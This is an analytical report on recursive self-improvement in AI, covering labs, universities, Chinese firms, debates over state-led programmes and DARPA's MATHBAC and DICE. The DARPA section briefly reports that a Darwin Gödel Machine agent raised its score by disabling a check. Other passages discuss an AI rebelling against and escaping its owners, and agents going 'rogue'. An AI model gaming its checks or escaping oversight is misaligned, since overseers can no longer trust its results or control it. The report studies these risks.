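Sakana plans four stages. It would first build models designed for agents, then use them in its AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In the third stage, agents would improve the models they run on, and in the fourth, countries and institutions with modest resources could build their own advanced AI. The AI Scientist already exists, and Nature published a paper on it in March 2026. Sakana has also seen self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in real use, and it treats such failures as the central engineering problem.

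### What universities contribute and borrow

Universities have supplied many of the published designs for hybrids. The University of British Columbia worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology on its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on SEAL. Oxford and Cambridge worked with Sakana on LLM-Squared, a 2024 project in which a language model wrote new training methods for language models. An evolutionary loop tested the methods, and one of them, DiscoPOP, improved on existing ways to train a model on people's preferences.

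Academic papers also tend to explain why a system works. Experiments that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, or froze the agent making the edits, gave other builders a good idea of which parts to copy. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted most of the evidence about its research that METR found most useful.

Universities mainly borrow other organisations' models. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and LM2LM relied on two from OpenAI. This gives a small group the results of training runs it could never afford. But the supplier can change the terms. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an announcement by Anthropic that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective at some work related to recursive self-improvement, without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this by altering prompts, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting some of its weights.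 It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Few people would notice if a supplier weakened its model, but university groups that study self-improvement are among the most likely to be affected. If their agent stopped improving, they couldn't easily tell whether their method had failed or the supplier had weakened the model. Researchers who need to repeat an experiment exactly have good reason to prefer a model they can keep on their own computers.

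Universities also lose people to the companies. Zitong Yang defended a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and by June was about to start work at OpenAI. Yang told Schlak that the main gap was verification, because AI still can't judge its own results well enough. Verification also made up 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement in an analysis cited in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a review of the field up to 21 November. A university group that found a cheaper reliable check could therefore contribute a lot without training a large model, though frontier companies would benefit too.

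### Open weights and distillation

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, retrain it and study its internals, and its maker can't quietly change the downloaded copy. Several of the cheapest experiments described earlier used such models from Chinese companies. ELITE ran on a DeepSeek model, while SEAL, the Mendel Gödel Machine and LM2LM's proposer used versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Someone who wants to build a hybrid that changes its own weights can start with an open model and avoid the largest single expense, which is training a capable model.

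Distillation also makes training cheaper. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The answers serve as worked examples of good behaviour, so the developer can skip much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Developers often distil their own models. Recursive, for example, used the full-precision version of Flint to train the compressed one.

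The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

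People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The answer affects how far these companies could go without access to American models. Distillation is a good way to catch up, but a model trained only to imitate another will rarely do much better than the original. To take the lead, its developer would have to add something else, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

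### Chinese companies and start-ups

Chinese developers began to talk openly about self-improving AI in 2026. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, named "self-evolution" as the main trend in AI over the following twelve months and said she saw an "actionable path" to it (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). The same month, the Shanghai company MiniMax said its M2.7 model had helped with its own development. ASI-Evolve, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for better model architectures, training data and learning algorithms.

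The larger companies followed. In July Tencent released Hyra-1.0, which it describes as a research agent that can recursively improve itself. ByteDance published three papers on "Self-Developing Agents" on 1 September. Later that month Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called recursive self-improvement the technical route to superintelligence and said the Qwen team was exploring it. On the same day Xiaomi released the open model series MiMo-V2.6, which it called a key step on that route. 虎嗅网 lists these announcements as signs that the companies are testing the idea in their own engineering. The announcements show that recursive self-improvement is a priority for the companies, but reveal little about how much faster their research has become. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about that.

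Tang Jie, a co-founder of the model company Z.ai (Zhipu), described the company's first practical work on recursive self-improvement in September. Tang regards recursive self-improvement as a critical route to artificial general intelligence but has warned that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

China's start-ups in this area mostly come from universities. Chen Yongchao, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, founded Chaoyan Intelligence (超衍智能) in June 2026, and it raised nearly 400 million yuan (a little under $60 million) in three months. It is trying to build self-improvement into the base model instead of adding an agent on top. Another Tsinghua professor, Liu Ziming, leads Yuanhuan Intelligence (元环智能), whose system is meant to propose its own hypotheses and design experiments. Government-backed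 funds have invested in both. Chaoyan's funding is less than a tenth of Recursive's, so it would have trouble training even one frontier model.

### Five levels towards "the last AI built by humans"

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Part of their motive was the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. Their paper ranks systems by how many decisions about improvement people have handed over. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels:

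| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what the model should learn next |
| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put about 370 (75.4%) at Levels 1 and 2, about 29 (5.9%) at Level 5, and the remaining 92 or so in between.

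Some present work reaches the top level because the scale measures who controls the process, regardless of how much the system gains. A hyperagent, for example, can rewrite the code it uses to improve itself, which seems to fit Level 5, but it runs on a frozen model and has not shown accelerating gains. Even at Level 5, people may set the goals, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto a release. A company could therefore reach Level 5 without meeting Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires full autonomy. The researchers regard lasting gains over successive generations of models as an unsolved problem. They expect the fastest progress in coding, because tests give immediate feedback, and slower progress in robotics, science and medicine.

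The November review by 虎嗅网 also placed most of the evidence at Level 2, with a little at Level 3. Its main example of Level 3 is Self-Rewriting, an experiment in which a model edits its own weights directly. A model with 27 billion weights improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. If that pattern holds for other methods, groups that can afford only small models may miss the effect.

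### Could a small team find a better method?

All these groups start from language models, where frontier companies have a large advantage. Others have looked for a different foundation, including Ben Goertzel, whose OpenCog Hyperon project aims to join language models and other neural networks to symbolic code, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel and colleagues describe a shared store that holds the system's knowledge and programs in the same form. Self-modification is a basic feature of the design, because a program in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, can look up and rewrite other programs, or itself, much as it would edit a fact. But the paper mainly sets out a framework, and doesn't demonstrate a system that gets better at improving itself.

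The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and expects language models to be replaced. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that they will never reach superintelligence, whatever scaffolding or extra training people add, and that a small group could reach it with a different learning method. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, seems to use much the same learning procedure throughout, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

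Byrnes guesses, from estimates of how much computation the brain does, that someone could train an AI with human-level ability on a single gaming graphics chip. That would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to build such an AI. The jump to superintelligence would not require recursive self-improvement, because most of the gain would come from the method itself.

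The opposing case starts from the past decade, in which the most capable models have needed ever more computation. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, named "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to self-improvement. Designs that look remarkable at small scale have also tended to disappoint. In 2025 a small company published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had only 27 million weights and did very well on visual puzzles that were hard for much larger language models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did about as well in its place.

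Byrnes replies that different learning methods turn computation into ability at different rates. Transformers already do this better than LSTMs, an older type of network, so the amount of computation today's models need doesn't show how much the next method will need. This is a fair answer to the claim that a method that needs little computation is impossible, but it doesn't support the figure of one gaming chip, which depends on Byrnes's view of how the brain works.

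Another objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people can fail for a long time to find an answer they badly want. Byrnes's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had gone unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians using AI proved it in November 2026. That weakens Byrnes's reply to critics who suggested that language-model agents would discover the new method. Byrnes expected the agents to be only useful research tools, like a software library. If AI can help settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, it might also help find a better learning method, and the frontier companies can run the most agents. A learning method is harder to search for than a proof, though, because no proof checker can confirm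 that it will work at scale.

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also begins only after someone makes the discovery. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying and failing to understand how the cortex learns. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not that a small team is likely to find it first. If one did, and the method became public, a frontier company could copy it and run it on hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The small team would stay ahead only if it kept the method secret or finished the remaining work before anyone else noticed.

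## The argument that military or state programmes will lead

A small team with a better learning method would find it hard to keep the method secret and pay for the work that followed. A government could do both. Some writers therefore expect a state, probably through its armed forces, to build the first AI that strongly improves itself, or to take it from whoever comes close. Their argument has four steps:

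1. Self-improving AI would give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage.
2. States can spend more than companies, keep better secrets and accept risks that companies avoid.
3. When one state starts a programme, or seems to, its rivals have to follow.
4. A state will therefore get there first, or will take over the company that is ahead.

People draw three predictions from this. Some think that a secret programme already leads. Others expect a government to absorb the leading companies, by seizing them or pushing them to merge. The most modest prediction is that companies will keep building the systems, and a state will direct those companies without owning them. Evidence for one prediction can count against another. An army that pays for a company's model probably has nothing better of its own, so the purchase fits the third prediction but makes the first less likely.

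### Who makes the argument

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a book chapter from the late 2010s, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that an AI should improve faster if its owners help it than if it rebels against them. A rebelling AI would have to escape and rebuild itself at the same time. Escaping favours a small, agile program that monitors its surroundings, while rebuilding requires a larger one that spends a long time on its own internals. An AI whose owners help it avoids this conflict, and they can rescue it if a bad change makes it halt. Turchin and Denkenberger thought the owners keenest to help an AI gain power over the outside world would be military.

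They also expected an AI built for defence to have distorted values. A system that must defeat its rivals puts winning ahead of its original purpose, and may never return to that purpose because it can always imagine another enemy. They compared this to the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives but spent enormous resources on its armed forces.

The argument about speed shows that a cooperative AI would beat a rebellious one, but not that an army would beat a company. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic already repair failed runs and supply their models with chips, and profit gives both companies a strong reason to continue. The argument about values is stronger because it applies to any AI built to defeat rivals, whether or not it comes first. Turchin and Denkenberger observed that companies and universities led the field at the time, but expected governments to seize civilian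 research if its military value became clear.

In *The Project*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that some form of US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

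Aschenbrenner's reasons were that companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, that competition would push them to rush, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He expected the government to react late and then all at once, as it did to Covid in March 2020. But he added that the project need not involve literal nationalisation, and that the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. His forecast therefore covers two very different outcomes, a merger under government control and a set of defence contracts.

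In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The commission stressed partnerships with private companies but did not set out a detailed investment plan. Its recommendations don't bind Congress, and this one isn't evidence that such a programme existed.

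*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), a military theorist's article from Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI as the ultimate weapon, which nuclear and conventional arms might be unable to deter. It names 2027 to 2030 as the critical period. In its opening story, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and the government seizes such systems in 2027 after the Supreme Court allows it. But Zweibelson observes that private industry has taken the lead in military technology from states over the past century. In a second story, set in 2030, American companies still make the breakthroughs, while China's government coordinates the work of ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. None of these writers claims that a secret state programme is already ahead.

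### How much a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Zweibelson thought that three to six months might be too little, because China could catch up before the United States had made use of its lead. The value of a lead depends on how fast both sides are improving. If each side's capability doubles every T months, and one side is L months ahead, then

advantage of the leader = 2^(L/T)

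Rapid self-improvement would make a short lead much more valuable, unless the follower stole the leader's work or further gains became harder to find. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The leader's margin also depends on the number of competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined 1,000 teams, each succeeding at a random time within one year, in which case the first would beat the second by about eight hours. They conceded that most AI teams were not trying to build general AI. With five serious teams, the same reasoning gives an average gap of two months.

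A much better model could help with cyberattacks almost at once, but new drones or missile defences would still need factories, materials and tests. A decisive advantage is therefore plausible if the lead is long or improvement is very fast, and doubtful otherwise.

Governments may act before anyone knows which case applies, because the fear of falling behind is enough to prompt them. That fear can also make an open state programme dangerous for the state that runs it. Zweibelson, like Turchin and Denkenberger, warns that a country about to lose the race might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

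### Money, secrecy and risk

States could once outspend any company on a technical project, but the AI companies' budgets have changed that. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) favoured deeper government involvement but doubted that the US government could pay for a national project alone. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion between them that year. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money.

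Congress could still find more money in an emergency, but Harris and Harris thought it would do so only after an AI system had shown that it could cause mass destruction, when it would be too late to build a secure project. Secure data centres and new chip designs take years, so a government in a hurry would have to use the chips and staff that the companies already had.

The case for states is stronger on secrecy. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. US agencies may not spy on American companies in the same way, so the Chinese government could learn of a breakthrough before the American government did. But this is a reason for the government to protect the companies' work, not to do the research itself. States also fail to keep secrets. The Manhattan Project hid its work from most of Congress and from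 Harry Truman while he was vice president, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

It isn't clear that states take more risks. Turchin and Denkenberger expected the first self-improving AI to come from people who were unusually hungry for power and willing to take risks. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay, suggests that governments are usually more patient than companies. A military programme might accept the danger of building a weapon but still take months to approve a purchase.

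Frontier research requires quick decisions about people and money, and AI companies make many of these every week when they choose which experiments to run. Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and AI researchers. Most of the energy, defence and national security experts they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day.

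### Reacting to a rival

A state can feel forced to start a programme even if its rival has none. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, describes how American and Chinese suspicions reinforce each other. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government would not let a company's principles limit its use of AI. American analysts often regard Chinese AI companies as effectively nationalised. Each government then tightens control over its own companies, which the other takes as confirmation of its suspicions.

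Such fears can drive policy, but they are a poor guide to what the rival is building. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing different lines of progress from American ones, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of their government's priorities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which takes a much more hostile view of China, calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and capital. On this account too, the Chinese state works through companies that publish their models. A government that wanted to copy this strategy would support its own companies and have no reason to move their researchers into a secret laboratory.

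### Atomic bombs, computer networks, electricity and jet engines

Supporters of a state project nearly always compare it to the Manhattan Project. Other technologies with great military value developed differently.

| Technology | Who did the early work | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Government laboratories, universities and industrial contractors | Paid for everything, kept it secret and owned the result |
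| ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet | Universities and a private contractor | The US Defense Department set the aim and paid; the work was largely open |
| Electricity | Inventors and private companies | Bought and regulated it |
| Jet engine | Engineers, mostly in private companies | Paid for much wartime development, then bought engines |

The atomic bomb had no commercial market, so only a government would pay for the huge plants needed to produce its uranium and plutonium. Because the bomb was only a weapon, the state also had good reason to control it from start to finish. ARPANET needed public money too, because in 1969 few businesses had any use for a network of distant computers. The Defense Department paid outsiders to build it and had no need to hide them.

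Frontier AI already had customers and investors by the time governments took a serious interest in it. In this respect it resembles electricity and jet engines. Every modern air force depends on both, but states mostly buy them and keep secret only what they add, such as an aircraft's design. An army could do the same with AI by joining a company's model to its own classified data, tools and scaffold, and the scaffold could be one that rewrites itself.

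The comparison with electricity is limited because a model that can do AI research, unlike a power station, might design a better successor. The main military advantage could then lie in the model itself, and a thief who copied its weights would gain all of that advantage. A government would then have reason to guard the weights much as it guards a bomb, so it might remain a customer for years and then suddenly want control.

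The Manhattan Project also began slowly. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000, and that the full effort did not begin until December 1941. He used this history to argue that government inaction now is weak evidence of what governments will do later. That is fair, but the delay mattered less in 1939 because no company was building a bomb. If a government waits two years to enter AI, companies will have made two more years of progress.

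### Whether a secret programme already leads

Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government was running a frontier AGI project, "at least as far as is publicly known". That qualification matters because a successful secret programme would leave little public evidence. Turchin and Denkenberger warned that the public learns about such projects many years late.

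Secret agencies have been ahead of public research before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Academic researchers published the idea in 1976, and Britain kept its earlier work secret until 1997. But the discovery needed only a few people and very little equipment.

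A frontier model would be hard to build in secret, because it would take vast numbers of advanced chips, enough electricity for a large town and probably hundreds of specialists. Few companies make such chips, and investors follow their sales closely. The specialists mostly work for a handful of employers and know one another. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. Missing papers would be a weaker clue now, since AI companies also keep many of their methods secret, but people would notice if hundreds of leading researchers left for unnamed employers.

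The US government's known behaviour is also evidence against it having a secret lead. Harris and Harris found that the government knew little about what the leading companies' models could do. By June 2026, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency with a better model of its own would have little reason to use Mythos, unless it wanted to hide that model.

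This reasoning assumes that a leading system requires a lot of computation. If Steven Byrnes is right that a different learning method could reach superintelligence on very little hardware, a small secret group could be ahead without anyone noticing. No public evidence suggests that one is. A secret lead would be believable only if someone found large numbers of missing chips, an unexplained data centre, a group of researchers who had disappeared from public view, or a cyberattack that no known model could have carried out.

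### Whether a government would take over the companies

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the US government towards a takeover. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold, for instance in cyberattack, biology or autonomous research. The government might learn too late of a major training run or a jump in ability. The armed forces might come to depend so heavily on frontier models that they demanded guaranteed access. Or China might make a breakthrough, or integrate its models into its armed forces in a way that threatened the American lead.

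Mythos was an early example of the first development, because Anthropic itself judged the model too dangerous for general release. Self-improving AI could bring about several of these developments at once, since a company that automated its research might cross the threshold for autonomous research and improve its models faster than officials could assess them.

China's government has more power over its companies, and therefore less need to seize them. It can steer them through licences, purchasing, access to computing power and party officials. The Cairo Review expects it to consider harsher measures in five situations:

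- A company became indispensable and resisted state guidance.
- A model caused a serious safety or political incident.
- A war, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threatened China's access to AI.
- American companies crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private companies with different priorities from the state's.
- Chinese companies moved their computing abroad or took foreign money in ways the government would not accept.

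Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences and direct instructions.

A takeover could also destroy the capability the government wanted to acquire, because a state can seize chips and weights but can't easily make researchers stay and work well. Harris and Harris report that a large share of frontier researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals. A secret American project would probably exclude many of them, and so lose some of the people who know best how to improve the models. Something similar happened in Britain after the government nationalised Power Jets, the company founded by the jet pioneer Frank Whittle, in 1944. Two years later, the government stopped the company from designing and building engines, and Whittle and many of his engineers left.

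Investors might also leave if a government took the profits, and the government would then have to replace their share of the funding for the companies' data centres. Harris and Harris therefore suggested that investors in a national project should keep some of the earnings from models that were safe to sell. Foreign customers might also switch to Chinese open-weight models if they feared that the US government could cut off their access.

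A takeover could still appeal to a government that cared more about control than speed, and a government might reasonably accept slower research if it believed the alternative was catastrophe. Fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances for one of them to release a dangerous system or use it to seize power. The essay on government control describes this as the main benefit, but weighs it against the risks of a more hostile race between states and the concentration of power among a few officials.

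Defence contracts and worried speeches are not enough to show that a government takeover is coming. Better evidence would include a law allowing the government to seize or merge the companies, several years of public funding comparable to the companies' own budgets, or an order to move research staff and model weights to government sites. According to the Cairo Review, the leading American companies were still in private hands by the middle of 2026, and seizure was an option only for a crisis. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still prove correct.

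### Bostrom's case for leaving development with companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that governments should avoid nationalisation. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to confiscate the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

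Bostrom's main reason is that property law and corporate governance are long established, while the rules for a national AGI project would be new and come under great strain. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. A rival government with a large stake in an American company would share its profits and have some say in its decisions, so it might feel less pressure to race or sabotage the work.

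Bostrom also disputes the claim that a national project would be fairer. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If a share p of the world's people owned a project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be

G = 1 − p

Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and most people would own almost nothing in either case. But the calculation contradicts the assumption that public ownership by one country would spread the benefits more widely than share ownership does.

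The model is weakest where it tries to protect the company from its host government. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys that, used together, could shut down the company's computers. A US government worried about Chinese spies and saboteurs would be unlikely to accept either measure. Bostrom also concedes that AGI companies would make tempting targets, since they might earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. Rival states would probably continue their own projects even if they owned shares.

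If AI advanced very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow. Bostrom therefore expects that effective oversight would require close ties between companies and the state, such as regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside companies or a public-private partnership. Companies would still own and build the systems.

### Direction without ownership

Harris and Harris wanted a national project and Bostrom wanted to avoid one, but they all expected companies to do the technical work under close government supervision. Aschenbrenner thought much the same outcome was possible. Of the three predictions, only state direction without ownership remains plausible, because it gives governments much of the control they want and leaves the researchers, chips and investors in place.

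The US government already treats defence companies this way. It usually owns no shares in companies like Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but it is their main customer. It decides who may see classified work, restricts what they can share with foreigners and places inspectors in their factories. It can block foreign investors, and under the Defense Production Act it can make companies put government orders first.

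Control could also begin less formally. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a few officials visit each leading company and politely ask to follow its progress. Existing laws on the export of military technology would probably give a company reason to cooperate, and the officials could ask for more as the systems improved.

The Cairo Review's analysis describes three stages of such control. The government first gains information through reports and tests. It then sets conditions, such as who may use a dangerous model. Finally, it brings the companies into its own operations, with classified versions of their models and a say in how they allocate computing power.

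By mid-2026 the United States had largely reached the first stage and begun the second. A June executive order created a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to new frontier models for 30 days before release. The government also imposed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around the model's safeguards, although Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the restriction. China started with much stronger powers over its companies.

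So far, this is mostly control over who can use a finished model. Investors still pay for most of the research and the companies decide what to study, so the leading efforts are not yet state programmes in the full sense. The difference matters for self-improving AI because a company can use a new model to speed up its own research before releasing it. A 30-day test before release would come too late to affect that work. To direct self-improvement, a government would need access to models still in training and the power to stop a company from using them to build the next one.

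## What defence and state programmes are building

Governments fund AI research, and a few of their programmes aim to build agents that change themselves. The clearest example comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA has no laboratories, so its programme managers pick a problem and pay companies and universities to work on it.

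### MATHBAC

In April 2026 DARPA invited proposals for MATHBAC, a programme on how AI agents communicate. Groups of agents mostly follow rules that their designers found by trial and error. *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) calls for a mathematical theory that predicts which rules will work, so that such groups can make scientific discoveries faster. DARPA hopes the results will also help in other fields, including military strategy.

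Phase I lasts 16 months and pays at most $2 million per award. The agents stay fixed during this phase. DARPA (2026) later told applicants that a team may start with agents it has already trained for its subject, as long as they don't change during or after an attempt at a problem.

Some Phase I teams will study how many agents a task needs, what kinds it needs, and which agents should communicate with each other. They will treat each agent as a mathematical operator that takes in text or numbers, changes its internal state and produces an output. Control engineers have long used this approach to predict how connected machines will behave. Other teams will look for general principles in scientific data. Their agents must first rediscover a known law after training only on papers written before its discovery, then find at least one new law. DARPA's example of a very hard goal is to rediscover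 the periodic table, then find something like it for molecules.

The agents would begin to evolve in Phase II, which DARPA plans to run for 18 months. The solicitation speaks of "orchestrating agentic self-evolution" and of letting the agents determine "what, when, how, and where to evolve". The changes could include:

- fine-tuning an agent, which alters its weights
- updating the knowledge that the agents share
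- changing the rules by which they communicate
- splitting one agent into several specialists
- creating new agents and giving them a place in the group

Agents could make these changes between or during attempts at a problem. A reward would guide the changes, based for instance on how quickly the group finished or how much text and energy it used. This would be a full hybrid, broader than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote a single agent's code around a frozen model.

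DARPA starts with fixed agents because it expects a group that already communicates well to evolve more efficiently than one that changes everything at once. This order should also make it easier to tell which change caused an improvement. Wu and colleagues had named interactions between successive changes as one of the main obstacles to self-improvement.

Teams must explain mathematically why their methods worked or failed, and DARPA will reject proposals that offer only better performance. Schmidhuber's proofs were meant to give a reason to expect that a change would help before anyone tested it, and a good theory could restore a little of that. Independent evaluators will set problems and check results, which is a useful safeguard because one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents raised its score by disabling a check.

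Phase II is still only a plan, and depends on available funding, the results of Phase I and a new round of proposals. If Phase I began on DARPA's estimated date of 15 September 2026, Phase II would run from January 2028 to July 2029. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, two months after Phase II would start.

The awards are also small. By the earlier estimate, $2 million would pay for one full training run of a model with 27 billion weights. The cost of the median OpenAI researcher's agents reached $2,400 a day in October, and at that rate $2 million would cover the agents of two or three researchers for the 16 months of Phase I.

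DARPA expected all MATHBAC proposals to be unclassified, allowed foreign organisations to take part and left basic research open to publication as far as possible. The solicitation cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sakana's AI Scientist as examples of recent progress. The evaluators will compare each team's results with the best scientific agents available at the time, so DARPA expects outside systems to keep improving.

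Small public programmes can still have large effects. The solicitation compares MATHBAC to TCP/IP, the communication rules that DARPA-funded researchers developed for computer networks. In DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020), Vint Cerf recalled that the architecture and a rough version of the rules took about six months. Commercial email reached the internet in 1989, and by 1995 companies had expanded the network so much that the US National Science Foundation shut down its own backbone. If MATHBAC develops the same way, DARPA will shape how evolving agents work together, and companies will run most of them.

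### An earlier attempt at machines that keep learning

DARPA had funded self-changing AI before, launching Lifelong Learning Machines in 2017 to develop systems that keep learning while in use. The main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, which later also affected SEAL. Researchers borrowed ideas from biology, such as replaying old experiences while learning something new, and measured whether each new task damaged older skills or made later tasks easier to learn.

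The programme produced methods and ways to measure them, but it didn't solve the problem for large models. Nearly a decade after it began, companies still sold language models whose weights stayed fixed in ordinary use. MATHBAC's Phase II would face the same problem whenever an agent fine-tuned itself.

### DICE and the control of large groups

A second DARPA programme, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), aims to keep a changing group of agents under control while it carries out long military missions without a central planner. A central planner limits how many agents can work together, and the whole group may fail if an enemy disables the planner.

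One method that DARPA suggests works like an auction. A user gives the mission to some of the agents, which pass it on to others. An agent that can do part of the work bids for that part and announces what remains for other agents to bid on. If an agent fails, the group auctions its task again without changing the rest of the plan.

The programme lasts 36 months, and the groups grow quickly:

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages between agents |
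|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million |

At first, the number of messages needed for planning may grow with the square of the number of agents. By Phase 3, it should ideally grow only in proportion to the number of agents. With 100,000 agents, the first rate could mean billions of messages, while the target allows ten per agent, or one million in total.

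Each agent also has to stick to its role. Language models tend to drift from their instructions over a long exchange, and an enemy could push them further with false information. One possible remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers record the activity a with and without an assigned role, and the difference gives a "role vector":

r = a(with role) − a(without role)

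If the agent starts to drift, a controller shifts its activity back towards the role:

a(new) = a + λr

λ sets the strength of the push. If λ is too large, the agent may become rigid and predictable, so DARPA also wants to measure whether agents still come up with varied plans. By Phase 3, the agents should keep to their roles for 10,000 steps while receiving misleading information. Closed commercial models don't expose their internal activity, so a controller for them would have to work through the agent's memory, instructions or incentives.

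DICE agents reorganise their group but leave the underlying models largely unchanged, so DICE is less self-modifying than MATHBAC's Phase II would be. DICE's designers are also more wary of self-evolution. They warn that groups of self-evolving agents become disorderly even when nobody attacks them, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and they want groups to withstand agents that go "rogue" by developing their own goals. An earlier DARPA notice limits the programme to simulations and excludes developing autonomous systems for the real world.

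### The Genesis Mission

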